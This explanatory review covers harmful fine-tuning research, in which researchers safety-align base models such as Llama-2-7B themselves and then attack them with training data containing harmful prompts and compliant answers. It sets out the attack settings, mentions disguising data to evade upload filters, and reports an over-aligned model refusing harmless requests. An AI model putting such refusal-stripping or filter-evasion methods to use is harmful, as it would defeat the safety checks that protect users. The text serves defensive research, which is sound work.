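# In-house safety alignment of small base models in harmful fine-tuning experiments

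## What does a harmful fine-tuning experiment test?

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-aligned language model on data that contains harmful prompts with compliant answers. It makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes after only a few such examples, while the model still does ordinary tasks about as well as before. In a typical experiment, researchers take a model that refuses harmful requests, train it on a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples, and then count how often it complies with harmful requests that were not in the training data. To test a defence, they run the same attack with and without it.

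A harmful fine-tuning experiment starts with a model that refuses harmful requests. Some researchers download a model that a company has already made safe. Many others download a base model and do the safety training themselves, usually in a short run on a public dataset. This second practice, in-house alignment, gives them control over the whole experiment, but it also means that the safety training they try to undo is their own.

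### Base models and chat models

A language model begins with pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A common example in this literature is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report pretraining it on 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, and the smallest in this family is Llama-2-7B. A base model can continue almost any text, but nobody has trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests. Meta deliberately left toxic material in Llama 2's pretraining data, partly so that people could adapt the model to tasks such as detecting hate speech. It warned that users should deploy the base models only after significant safety tuning.

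Llama-2-7B-chat is the base model after two further kinds of training. Instruction training teaches a model to answer requests as an assistant would, and safety training teaches it which requests to refuse and how. Meta's annotators wrote 27,540 prompts with answers, then made more than a million comparisons between pairs of model answers. Both sets included safety examples. The two kinds of training are worth distinguishing because an early chat version, with supervised training alone, was already a competent assistant but didn't refuse reliably. In one of the paper's examples, it wrote a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars when requested, while the final version refused.

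Llama-2-7B-chat is a production-aligned model, meaning its developer gave it full instruction and safety training before release. A researcher who starts from the base model, Llama-2-7B, has to at least train it to refuse harmful requests.

### How the training works

The simplest way to supply them is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

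$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to every token of the written answer. Only the answer counts: Touvron and colleagues set the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero.

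Nothing in this formula concerns safety. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence, pairs the prompt "How to make a bomb?" with the answer "Sorry, I cannot help you" in a sample of its alignment data. If the refusal is replaced with instructions, minimising the same loss trains the model to stop refusing. In many of these experiments, the safety training and the attack are the same procedure with different answers in the data.

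Running it on every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learn only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the GPU memory by a factor of three.

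Companies usually do more than SFT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_r$. The loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then generates its own answers, and further training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but trains the language model on them directly, without an explicit reward model (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*).

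A widely used survey of the field, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), ranks these options for experimenters by how close each comes to practice, with RLHF first, SFT on all weights second and SFT with LoRA third. RLHF is also the most expensive and SFT with LoRA the least, which partly explains why so many experiments use SFT with LoRA.

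### Who controls what

Most of the experiments imitate a commercial product called fine-tuning-as-a-service. A provider aligns a model and offers it to customers. A customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the aligned model on it, and the provider then runs the resulting model on its own servers and sends the customer its answers. The attack enters through the upload. In the notation of Akram and colleagues, the customer's data is a mixture

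$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{user}} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{D}_{B} + p\,\mathcal{D}_{H}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_B$ is the ordinary task data, $\mathcal{D}_H$ is the harmful data and $p$ is the harmful ratio. With 1,000 examples and $p = 0.1$, the provider trains on 900 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. At $p = 0$ the attack reduces to benign fine-tuning, which can also weaken refusals.

The customer controls only the data. The provider chooses the training algorithm, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and may filter the upload or alter the model afterwards. Huang and colleagues also assume the provider already has two datasets: an alignment dataset of harmful prompts with safe answers, and a harmful dataset with compliant answers for building defences. The harmful dataset must not overlap with the attacker's examples, because success against examples used to tune the defence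 would be weak evidence that it works. A customer may upload harmful data on purpose, for instance to create legal trouble for the provider that serves the model. A customer may also have collected it by accident and never checked, which they consider more common.

Huang and colleagues say that repeating the safety training after every upload would cost the provider too much per customer and could undo some of what the customer paid for. They report that OpenAI and Google began filtering uploaded data after the first attacks appeared. But an open moderation model they tested let through 7.71% of the harmful examples and rejected 3.64% of the harmless ones, and attackers have since learned to encode or disguise their data. Most of the defence papers in the survey nonetheless use undisguised data. The typical experiment therefore measures how well a model's refusals survive harmful examples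 that have already reached the training run, not how secure a complete commercial service is.

An attacker has far more control in the open-weight case, because anyone can download and retrain a model once its developer has published the weights. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) lets the attacker choose the data, the objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates, so the defender can act only before release. The attacker wants a model that is both compliant and capable, so a defence also succeeds if the attack leaves the model too incoherent to be useful. A service provider with a paying customer would normally count that outcome as a failure. Huang and colleagues doubt that the open-weight problem is a reasonable one to set, because a user with full control can always train for longer, and because they see no clear responsibility on the developer's part for what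 users do to their own copies. Others treat it as the main case, and results from one setting do not necessarily hold in the other.

### Measuring the damage

Experimenters report two kinds of number, one for safety and one for usefulness.

Experimenters usually measure safety by the harmful score, the percentage of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier flags as harmful. The classifier is a separate model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. A popular choice is the moderation model published with BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues tested the same moderation model as a filter. If its error rates in that test carry over to scoring, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still score about 3.6, and one that gave harmful answers half the time would score about 48. Differences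 of a point or two near the bottom of the scale therefore mean little by themselves.

Other papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely, according to a judge. The judge is often a large language model such as GPT-4, which rates the harmfulness of each answer, commonly from 1 to 5. The ASR is then the share of answers whose rating reaches a chosen cut-off. Some researchers instead search the answers for stock refusal phrases. Huang and colleagues regard GPT-4's ratings as accurate and well accepted but expensive. The free classifier is the practical alternative for groups that can't pay. Two papers can therefore report what looks like the same quantity but use different test prompts, judges and cut-offs.

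The choice of measure may even change which defence ranks best. Akram and colleagues attacked several defended versions of Llama-2-7B and scored each one by OpenAI's moderation classifier and by refusal rate. A combination of two defences had the lowest classifier score, 0.315, but one of those defences alone kept the highest refusal rate, 50%. Both results can hold because a model can fail to refuse and still give a reply that a classifier wouldn't flag, such as a vague or garbled one. The evidence is thin. They used ten prompts and a single run per configuration, so the 50% is five refusals, and they describe the result as an observed pattern.

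Usefulness is easier to measure. Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on the customer's ordinary task, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, or getting the right final answer to school mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues find that for Llama-2-7B, the harmful score rises substantially with the harmful ratio $p$, while fine-tune accuracy barely changes. A provider that checked only the model's performance on the customer's task would therefore miss the increase in harmfulness.

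### What a defence has to achieve

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, turned these two concerns into conditions for a successful defence. Resistance comes in a strong and a weak form. The defender first picks a threshold $\phi$, the most harmfulness it will accept. A model has strong resistance if its harmfulness $f$ stays under the threshold however long the attacker trains:

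$$f(M_t, \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every training step } t$$

Weak resistance requires only that the attacker need many steps to cross the threshold, ideally more than the attacker can run. Stability requires that the defended model perform about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one. Rosati and colleagues add that resistance should extend to harmful data the defender has never seen and, optionally, that the model should remain trainable for harmless purposes.

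Huang and colleagues adopted the terms resistance and stability for the service setting but redefined stability to mean that the model performs about equally well on the customer's task with or without the defence. This is closer to what Rosati and colleagues call trainability. Most of the experiments follow the survey in using harmful score to measure resistance and fine-tune accuracy to measure stability.

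A defence can pursue these goals at three points in the service pipeline. An alignment-stage defence changes the safety training itself, before any customer data arrives, for example by simulating a harmful update and training the model so that such an update makes little headway. A fine-tuning-stage defence changes how the provider trains on the customer's data, perhaps by mixing in some safety examples or by keeping the weights close to those of the aligned model. A post-fine-tuning defence repairs the model afterwards, for instance by finding the weights most responsible for harmful answers and setting them to zero. (The survey also lists a few attempts to act earlier still, by removing harmful text from the pretraining data.)

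All three start from, or produce, a model that refuses. Rosati and colleagues state that their framework assumes a model that is safe before the attack, and one of the thresholds they recommend is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model. Meta set that starting point for Llama-2-7B-chat, but experimenters who align a model in-house set it themselves when they choose the safety examples and the length of training. In-house alignment is common, especially when the defence is itself a form of safety training. Of the ten alignment-stage defences for language models that Huang and colleagues tabulate, seven began from a model with no prior alignment.

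That makes a single harmful score hard to interpret. A high score after the attack might mean that fine-tuning is dangerous to aligned models in general, or only that brief training on refusals produced weak alignment. A low score might be due to the defence, or partly to safety examples that closely resemble the test prompts. Running the same attack on an undefended model helps, but that model has usually been through the same in-house alignment. It is unclear what an experiment measures when the same researchers align the model and then attack it.

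## How do researchers align a base model themselves?

To align a base model in-house, researchers take 1,000 to 10,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers from a public dataset. They train a LoRA adapter (the matrices $B$ and $A$) on these pairs until the model reproduces the answers almost perfectly. Some then measure how often the model still answers harmfully. The attack starts from the resulting checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. The process is quick. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) aligned a model on 5,000 examples in 0.54 hours.

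### A worked example

In their survey, Huang and colleagues align Llama-2-7B themselves instead of using the chat version, because they want to track the model's loss on its own alignment data. Their alignment dataset is 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers from BeaverTails. They train for 50 epochs (full passes over the dataset) using the AdamW optimizer, with a learning rate of 1e-3, which scales the size of each update, and a weight decay of 0.1, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero.

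The results come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024). *Vaccine* lists the same optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, and also gives an adapter rank of 8 and a batch size of five. But it puts the alignment dataset at 2,000 examples, which would double the run from 10,000 updates to 20,000, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which dataset size is right.

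Researchers train for 50 epochs because the loss on the alignment data is close to zero by then. In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues aimed for a loss of around 0.01 and chose the other settings to reach it, because a smaller learning rate or a larger batch tended to leave training stuck at a high loss. If the loss is averaged over tokens, as it normally is, 0.01 means that the model gives each correct next token a probability of about $e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99$, so it has more or less memorised the safe answers.

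A model can memorise safe answers and still answer many new harmful requests unsafely. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 BeaverTails examples until the alignment loss was almost zero. Even before any attack, the moderation model flagged 33.9% of its answers to unseen harmful questions. In a *Vaccine* run that was close to plain SFT, the attack raised the alignment loss from 0.0040 to only 0.0437, which corresponds to a probability of about 96% per token, yet the harmful score after the attack was 54.4. The model could still continue its memorised safe answers, given the preceding words, while it answered more than half of the new questions harmfully. A near-zero alignment loss therefore shows that training has converged, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

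The harmful score of the aligned checkpoint is a better check, but it also has a problem. In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues report a score of 72.6 for Llama-2-7B before any alignment or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning this unaligned model on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, lowered its score to 34.2. The aligned model scored 48.6 after the same harmless fine-tuning, so by this measure safety training appears to have made the model worse.

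The transcripts explain the result. Fine-tuning on one-word labels had taught the unaligned model to give one-word answers, so when asked how to blind someone temporarily, it replied "blind", and the classifier had nothing to flag. The aligned model had learned during alignment to answer in full sentences, and some of its answers were harmful. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the unaligned model also learned to give proper answers, and its harmful score rose to 81.0, compared with 52.6 for the aligned model. A low harmful score is therefore evidence of safety only if the model can also give coherent answers.

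The last step is to attack the aligned checkpoint by fine-tuning it on data that includes harmful examples. In the survey's example, the customer's dataset mixes SST2 sentences with harmful BeaverTails pairs, 1,000 examples in all. The model trains on it for 20 epochs, or 20,000 example passes, at a learning rate of 1e-5, a hundredth of the rate used for alignment. Huang and colleagues chose the low rate because a higher one did more damage to safety without improving accuracy on the customer's task. A service provider would presumably make the same choice, but someone who had downloaded the weights would have no reason to, so the attack in these experiments is fairly mild.

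### What counts as a safe answer?

Most of the data in these experiments comes from BeaverTails, a dataset that Ji and colleagues published in 2023. Researchers align the model on the dataset's safe answers, attack it with the unsafe ones, and test it on a held-out set of questions. The BeaverTails moderation model labels an answer as harmless or assigns it one or more kinds of harm, including animal abuse, discrimination, drugs and weapons, theft and other property crime, and incitement to violence.

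Using one data source for every stage is convenient and makes the stages easy to match. But researchers then test the aligned model on new questions that resemble those in its alignment data, so a good score doesn't establish that it would handle harmful requests from other sources.

In the original dataset, a "safe" answer is a harmless one, and it need not be a refusal. Huang and colleagues give a refusal as their sample alignment answer in *Vaccine*, but they describe the purpose of the training as teaching answers that are both helpful and harmless, and their models often behave that way. When asked for the scariest way to discipline a pet dog, the model with their defence recommended praise and treats. In their *Lisa* paper, a defended model was asked how to steal a neighbour's cat. It replied that this would be illegal and suggested asking to borrow the cat. A model that trains on such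 data learns to discuss harmful topics in full sentences while learning to keep the discussion harmless.

Later papers mostly use a different version of the data, which Rosati and colleagues prepared for RepNoise, a defence that tries to turn the model's internal representations of harmful text into random noise. They added to BeaverTails to make matched sets of safe and harmful answers. In the survey, Huang and colleagues call the safety data, in which the safe answer is a refusal, BeaverTails-refusal. *Booster* uses this version. In one of its samples, someone asks how deep to bury a body so that a search dog won't find it, and the defended model describes itself as a "responsible and ethical AI language model" and advises against doing so.

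The two versions seem to produce very different models. After benign fine-tuning on SST2, plain SFT on 10,000 ordinary BeaverTails examples gave a harmful score of 34.6 in *Lisa*, while plain SFT on 5,000 refusal examples gave 1.3 in *Booster*. (The classifier's error rate on harmless text would predict about 3.6; the score is presumably lower because stock refusals are easier to recognise than other harmless answers.) The amount of training can't explain the difference, because the model with the better score had half as many examples and a third as many example passes. The two runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and adapter rank, and nobody varied the answers alone, but the form of the answers is still the most likely cause. A model that has learned to refuse can give nearly the same reply to every harmful question, whereas a model that has learned from harmless replies needs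 to find a suitable one each time.

Two papers can both report that they "aligned Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails" and still begin their attacks from models that differ by more than 30 points.

### Settings in four papers

The table below lists the alignment settings from four defence papers. The harmful scores are for Llama-2-7B after plain SFT alignment, with no defence. A dash means the main text gives no number.

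| | Huang and colleagues, *Vaccine* | Huang and colleagues, *Lisa* | Huang and colleagues, *Booster* | *Antibody* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama-2-7B, OPT-2.7B, Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B, OPT-2.7B, Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2-7B |
| Alignment data | BeaverTails, safe answers | BeaverTails, safe answers | BeaverTails-refusal | Refusals, with a data set-up modelled on *Booster* |
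| Examples | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | – |
| Epochs | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Example passes | 100,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | – |
| Learning rate | 1e-3 | 1e-3 | 5e-4 | 5e-4 |
| Batch size | 5 | 5 | 10 | 16 (10 for Gemma-2-9B) |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 8 | 32 | – |
| Harmful score before any fine-tuning | – | 33.9 | – | – |
| Harmful score after benign fine-tuning | 48.6 (SST2) | 34.6 (SST2) | 1.3 (SST2) | 2.05 (school mathematics) |
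| Test prompts | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 699 |

Three of the four papers come from one group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which also wrote the survey. *Antibody* comes mainly from Monash University but closely follows the group's later settings. The columns therefore agree mostly because the papers reused the group's settings, not because several laboratories independently found that 20 epochs at 5e-4 is the right amount of safety training.

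Only one column has a harmful score for the aligned model before any further training. The usual substitute is the score from the "clean" condition, in which the customer's data contains nothing harmful. This is reasonable if benign fine-tuning changes the model little, and in *Lisa* benign fine-tuning changed the harmful score by less than a point. But it can also change what a model can output, as the one-word answers show.

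Harmful scores are much safer to compare within a paper than between papers, even for unaligned models. *Vaccine* and *Lisa*, which come from the same group, both fine-tuned an unaligned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, with the same task, learning rate, batch size, adapter rank and number of epochs. The harmful score was 77.6 in *Vaccine* and 54.5 in *Lisa*. The papers used different numbers of test questions, but with 500 questions the standard error is only about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap. The cause is unclear.

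The choice of starting model matters too. In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues gave three models the same refusal training and then attacked each with data that was 10% harmful. With SST2 as the ordinary task, the undefended scores were 33.7 for Llama-2-7B, 64.3 for Gemma-2-9B and 25.5 for Qwen-2-7B. With school mathematics as the task, they were 23.2, 26.4 and 37.9, so Qwen-2-7B went from the most resistant model to the least. The same recipe clearly doesn't produce a fixed amount of safety. (One model in the table, Vicuna-7B, isn't strictly a base model, because its developers had already tuned it on chat conversations.)

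### Where a defence enters the recipe

Plain SFT alignment is also the control condition. To test an alignment-stage defence, researchers keep the alignment dataset and the number of epochs and change the loss. Vaccine, for instance, trains the model to keep giving safe answers while something disturbs its hidden embeddings, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(w, \epsilon)$$

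Here $w$ is the model's weights, $\epsilon$ is the disturbance across all the layers, and $\rho$ limits its size. Each update takes two passes through the model. The first finds the disturbance that would raise the alignment loss most, and the second updates the weights with that disturbance in place. The idea is that fine-tuning on harmful data also shifts the embeddings, so a model trained with artificial shifts should withstand the real ones better. The extra pass roughly doubles the time per update, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama-2-7B. A later variant, T-Vaccine, disturbs only some of the layers, which saves enough memory to train on a consumer graphics card.

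Booster also uses a harmful dataset. With $f$ as the loss on the alignment dataset and $h$ as the loss on the harmful one, it minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda \left( h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right) \right)$$

The term in large brackets is how much one simulated step of harmful training, of size $\alpha$, would lower the harmful loss. Keeping it small should make real harmful training less effective. At $\lambda = 0$ only $f$ remains, which is ordinary SFT alignment. In the main comparison, with SST2 data that was 10% harmful, the SFT model scored 33.7 and the Booster model 8.3. Booster also trained on 5,000 harmful examples that the SFT model never saw, so the difference isn't due to the loss alone, though Huang and colleagues found that 50 were enough for the defence to work. Alignment took 1.86 hours with Booster and 0.54 with SFT.

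*Antibody* builds on Booster's formula. It recalculates $\lambda$ at every step and adds a term that trains the model to refuse even after the simulated harmful step. During the customer's fine-tuning it then uses the aligned model's own judgement to filter the data. For a prompt $x$ with answer $y$, it computes

$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer and $y_r$ is a generic refusal. An example with a low $r$ is one that the model would rather refuse, and it gets little weight in the update. This works only if the alignment run has already made refusals likely for harmful prompts and unlikely for ordinary ones, so the quality of the in-house alignment is part of the defence.

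Fine-tuning-stage defences usually leave the alignment run unchanged, but several reuse its data during fine-tuning. Lisa alternates between 100 updates on the alignment dataset and 900 on the customer's data, with a penalty for moving far from the weights at the last switch. Huang and colleagues use the same 10,000 examples for this as for the original alignment. They also test VLGuard, a simpler method that mixes safety examples into the customer's data, using 1,000 examples from the same set. In these cases, a better alignment dataset could improve the result through either the original alignment or the reuse during fine-tuning.

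### One adapter or two

At the end of the alignment run, the safety training exists as a low-rank correction $B_s A_s$ on top of the original weights. Researchers can then do one of two things. In *Vaccine* and *Lisa*, they merge the correction into the weights and start a fresh adapter for the customer's data:

$$W = (W_0 + B_s A_s) + B_u A_u$$

During the attack, the sum in brackets stays frozen and only $B_u$ and $A_u$ change. The alternative is to keep a single adapter and continue training $B_s$ and $A_s$ during the attack, which overwrites the matrices that hold the safety training.

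Merging the alignment adapter into the base weights doesn't guarantee that the alignment will survive fine-tuning. If both adapters have rank 8 and cover the same weight matrices, the new one can represent $-B_s A_s$ exactly and so cancel the alignment completely. Whether training finds such a solution has to be tested. Huang and colleagues compared the two designs in *Vaccine*. With plain SFT alignment, the merged version had a lower harmful score on SST2 (55.7 against 58.2) and on a news-classification task (53.4 against 59.0), but a higher one on school mathematics (77.6 against 70.6). These differences are comparable to the improvements reported for some defences, so a paper needs to specify its adapter design and use the same one for every method where possible. Huang and colleagues had to implement one baseline, EWC, which penalises movement away from the aligned weights, with a single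 adapter, while the main methods had two.

### The prompt template

A base model has no built-in format for conversation, so researchers need to supply one. *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and *Booster* all use the template from Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. It opens with "Below is an instruction that describes a task", followed by labelled slots for an instruction, an optional input and the response. A harmful question goes in the instruction slot, and the input slot stays empty. For SST2, the instruction is to give the sentiment in one word, and the film-review sentence goes in the input slot.

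*Booster* uses this one template for alignment, the attack and testing. This makes the experiment consistent and probably also makes the attack more effective, because the model is trained on the harmful examples in the same format in which it learned to refuse. Another defence, PTST, relies on using different prompts, with a general system prompt during fine-tuning and a safety prompt added only when the model is in use. The template is therefore an experimental variable, although most papers mention it only in an appendix.

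### No ordinary instructions

The standard alignment procedure does not teach the model to be useful. The alignment datasets in *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and *Booster* consist of harmful prompts with safe answers, and contain no ordinary requests, such as for recipes, summaries or help with code. The CTRL defence is an exception. Huang and colleagues note in *Lisa* that it mixes harmless questions and answers on general subjects into the alignment data.

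The effect is easy to see when the aligned model is tested before any customer fine-tunes it. In *Vaccine*, a model aligned with the defence labelled 17.6% of SST2 sentences correctly. Guessing between the two possible labels would give around 50%, so the model must often have failed to produce a label at all. On school mathematics it got 2.2%. When Huang and colleagues ran Lisa with all of its updates on the alignment data and none on the customer's, accuracy on SST2 was 3.56%.

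Fine-tuning on the customer's task repairs most of this damage, but some can remain. In *Booster*, the SFT-aligned model reached only 81.5% on SST2 after clean fine-tuning, while the Booster-aligned one reached 92.9%. Huang and colleagues suspect that plain SFT had overfitted and taught the model to refuse harmless questions as well. Consistent with this, the SFT model's accuracy rose to 91.7% when 5% of the customer's data was harmful, perhaps because the compliant answers in that data made it refuse less. If so, the undefended model in this experiment was over-trained on refusals, and harmful fine-tuning taught it some of the compliance it would have learned from ordinary instruction training.

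## Why not start from a released chat model?

Many researchers skip the alignment run by downloading a chat model such as Llama-2-7B-chat. Those who align a base model themselves argue that they know what safety training the model received, and that some defences have to be part of that training.

Huang and colleagues make the fullest case for starting from a base model in an appendix to their survey, where they present their answers as personal opinion, not as norms for the field. They concede that a chat model is simpler for developing a fine-tuning-stage or post-fine-tuning defence. But they worry that outsiders don't know how the company aligned it, so a defence might be "effective only because some unknown procedures are taken in the alignment process". For an alignment-stage defence, they consider a base model more reasonable because a provider could build the defence into the safety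 training it has to do anyway.

### Knowing what caused the result

The worry about unknown procedures is about internal validity, or whether an experiment correctly identifies the cause of its result. Suppose a defence lowers the harmful score of an attacked chat model from 60 to 10. Meta's safety training can't explain the drop by itself, because the undefended model had the same training. But the defence might work only in combination with something Meta did, and the researchers would then wrongly credit the defence alone.

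Safe LoRA, a post-fine-tuning defence, is a case where this could easily happen. It subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's,

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

and treats the difference as the direction of safety. Where the customer's update differs too much from its projection onto that direction, Safe LoRA keeps only the projection. But $V$ contains everything Meta did between the two models, including the training on ordinary instructions. If the defence works, no outsider can tell which part of $V$ is responsible. Researchers who had made both models could leave out one ingredient, retrain and see.

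In-house alignment lets researchers test whether a defence depends on the alignment recipe, but only if they try more than one. A defence tested with a single in-house recipe might depend on that recipe just as easily as on Meta's. For instance, it might work only because the model's refusals are nearly identical. Other groups know the recipe and could check this, but papers that copy each other's settings don't. A base model also has unknowns, because Meta ran the pretraining too.

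Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, make much better use of the control. They studied whether safety survives fine-tuning less well when the alignment data resembles the customer's data. They started from a base model because most instruction-tuned models are already safety-aligned, and the companies that released them haven't published how they aligned them.

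The same paper also uses Llama-2-7B-chat, to compare kinds of customer data. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100 list-style examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers, and compared the damage with that from other subsets. The chat model was enough for this comparison, but to compare kinds of alignment data they had to do the alignment themselves. They trained Llama-2-7B on 52,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public instruction dataset, mixed with safe answers to BeaverTails prompts. For each customer task, they ranked the safety examples by how similar their internal representations in the model were to those of the task data, and took equal numbers from the top and bottom of the ranking.

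With 5,000 safety examples, the two models began almost equally safe, with harmful scores of 7.00 and 6.67. After fine-tuning on 52,000 Alpaca examples, the model with the similar safety data scored 44.67 and the other 39.67. The scores appear to be percentages of about 300 answers, so the five-point gap could easily be chance, although most of the paper's other comparisons differ in the same direction. The design is still sound, because only the choice of safety examples differed between the two runs. Nobody outside Meta can vary the safety examples in Llama-2-7B-chat's own training to make the same comparison.

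Meta's procedure can still influence a model aligned in-house. Hsiung and colleagues wanted safety behaviour like that of Llama-2-7B-chat, so they used that model's replies to the BeaverTails prompts as the alignment data. They know every example in the dataset, but they don't know why the chat model answered as it did.

In-house alignment does not improve external validity, which is whether a result holds in other settings, and this is what a provider mostly cares about. If a defence works only because of some unknown property of a chat model, the researchers have misunderstood it, but it still works for a provider that serves that model. The same provider may have no use for a defence that researchers understand perfectly on a model trained on 5,000 refusals.

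An attack on a self-aligned model plausibly reveals a weakness that chat models share. Akram and colleagues argue that SFT, RLHF and DPO all leave a model with the same vulnerability, because further training can weaken whatever alignment they install. But this doesn't establish how large the weakness is in a chat model, or whether a particular defence will help there.

### Measuring the alignment loss

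Huang and colleagues also had a more practical reason to align the model themselves. They needed the alignment data to track the alignment loss, which rose with the harmful ratio. Embedding drift, their term for the distance between the model's hidden embeddings of the alignment data before and after fine-tuning, rose too. Access to the data was useful because the drift gave them the idea for Vaccine.

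The argument is literally correct, since nobody without Meta's alignment data can compute Llama-2-7B-chat's loss on it. But researchers could easily record the chat model's refusals to a set of harmful prompts before the attack and track the loss on those instead. Nor does a model need to have trained on the alignment data for researchers to measure its alignment loss or embedding drift. Huang and colleagues measured both on a model that had never been aligned. Its alignment loss started high and stayed flat, while its embeddings drifted, though less than those of the aligned model.

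With a chat model, researchers couldn't say that the model is forgetting particular examples from its training. That seems a minor drawback, because the alignment loss is a poor guide to safety anyway. The survey also measured the loss on harmful answers. Training on harmful data lowered it, even for answers that the attack didn't use, which suggests that what the model learns from the attack extends to new harmful questions. Anyone can measure this loss on any model with open weights.

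### Defences that belong inside the alignment

The argument is stronger for alignment-stage defences such as Vaccine and Booster, which change the loss used to train the model to refuse. Meta finished that training before it released the chat model, so researchers can't change it. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, describes the whole category in these terms. To test such a method as intended, researchers need to align a model themselves.

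RepNoise and TAR count as alignment-stage defences, but both were applied to models that were already aligned, as an extra round of training before release. TAR simulates an attack during training and is meant to keep the model's loss on harmful answers high afterwards. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) also applies SpecDef, a method for making a model resist further training, to the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Starting from an aligned model suits the open-weight problem because the developer already has a finished chat model to harden.

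An extra round of training also has to preserve what the chat model can already do. TAR therefore includes a loss term on harmless questions and answers. Booster drops this term, which reduces the computation needed. But the Booster experiments used base models that had never been general assistants, so they could hardly have shown a decline in a chat model's general abilities.

The argument has little force for the other two stages. A fine-tuning-stage defence starts from an aligned model and can run however that model was aligned. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran Lisa, Antidote and Panacea on three released chat models, although the survey lists all three methods as starting from non-aligned ones. Lisa needs some safety data during fine-tuning, but researchers can take that from any public dataset. A group that aligns a base model to test Lisa must therefore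 rely on the argument from internal validity. Another likely motive is comparison, since a paper that ranks Lisa against Vaccine has to start both from the same base model.

### What researchers choose in practice

The survey lists 38 selected defences in a table and labels each with its type of starting model. The label counts by stage are as follows.

| Stage of the defence | Non-aligned | Aligned | No label | Total |
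|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Fine-tuning | 4 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| Post-fine-tuning | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 17 | 20 | 1 | 38 |

Researchers mostly use non-aligned models for alignment-stage defences (one of the eight is for image generators) and aligned models for fine-tuning-stage defences, as one would expect from the arguments. They are divided on which to use for post-fine-tuning defences.

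At least one label in the table is wrong. SafetyLock, a post-fine-tuning defence, is listed as non-aligned, but *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024), which introduced it, used the chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B along with Mistral-Large-2. The method needs an aligned model because it finds the attention heads that best separate safe from unsafe answers in the original chat model, then strengthens that signal after fine-tuning. With this correction, the totals are 16 non-aligned and 21 aligned, and six of the nine post-fine-tuning defences use chat models.

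Several of the survey's other labels are correct. Vaccine, Lisa and Booster started mainly from base models. The passages the survey quotes from the papers behind Freeze, PTST and Freeze+ describe fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat.

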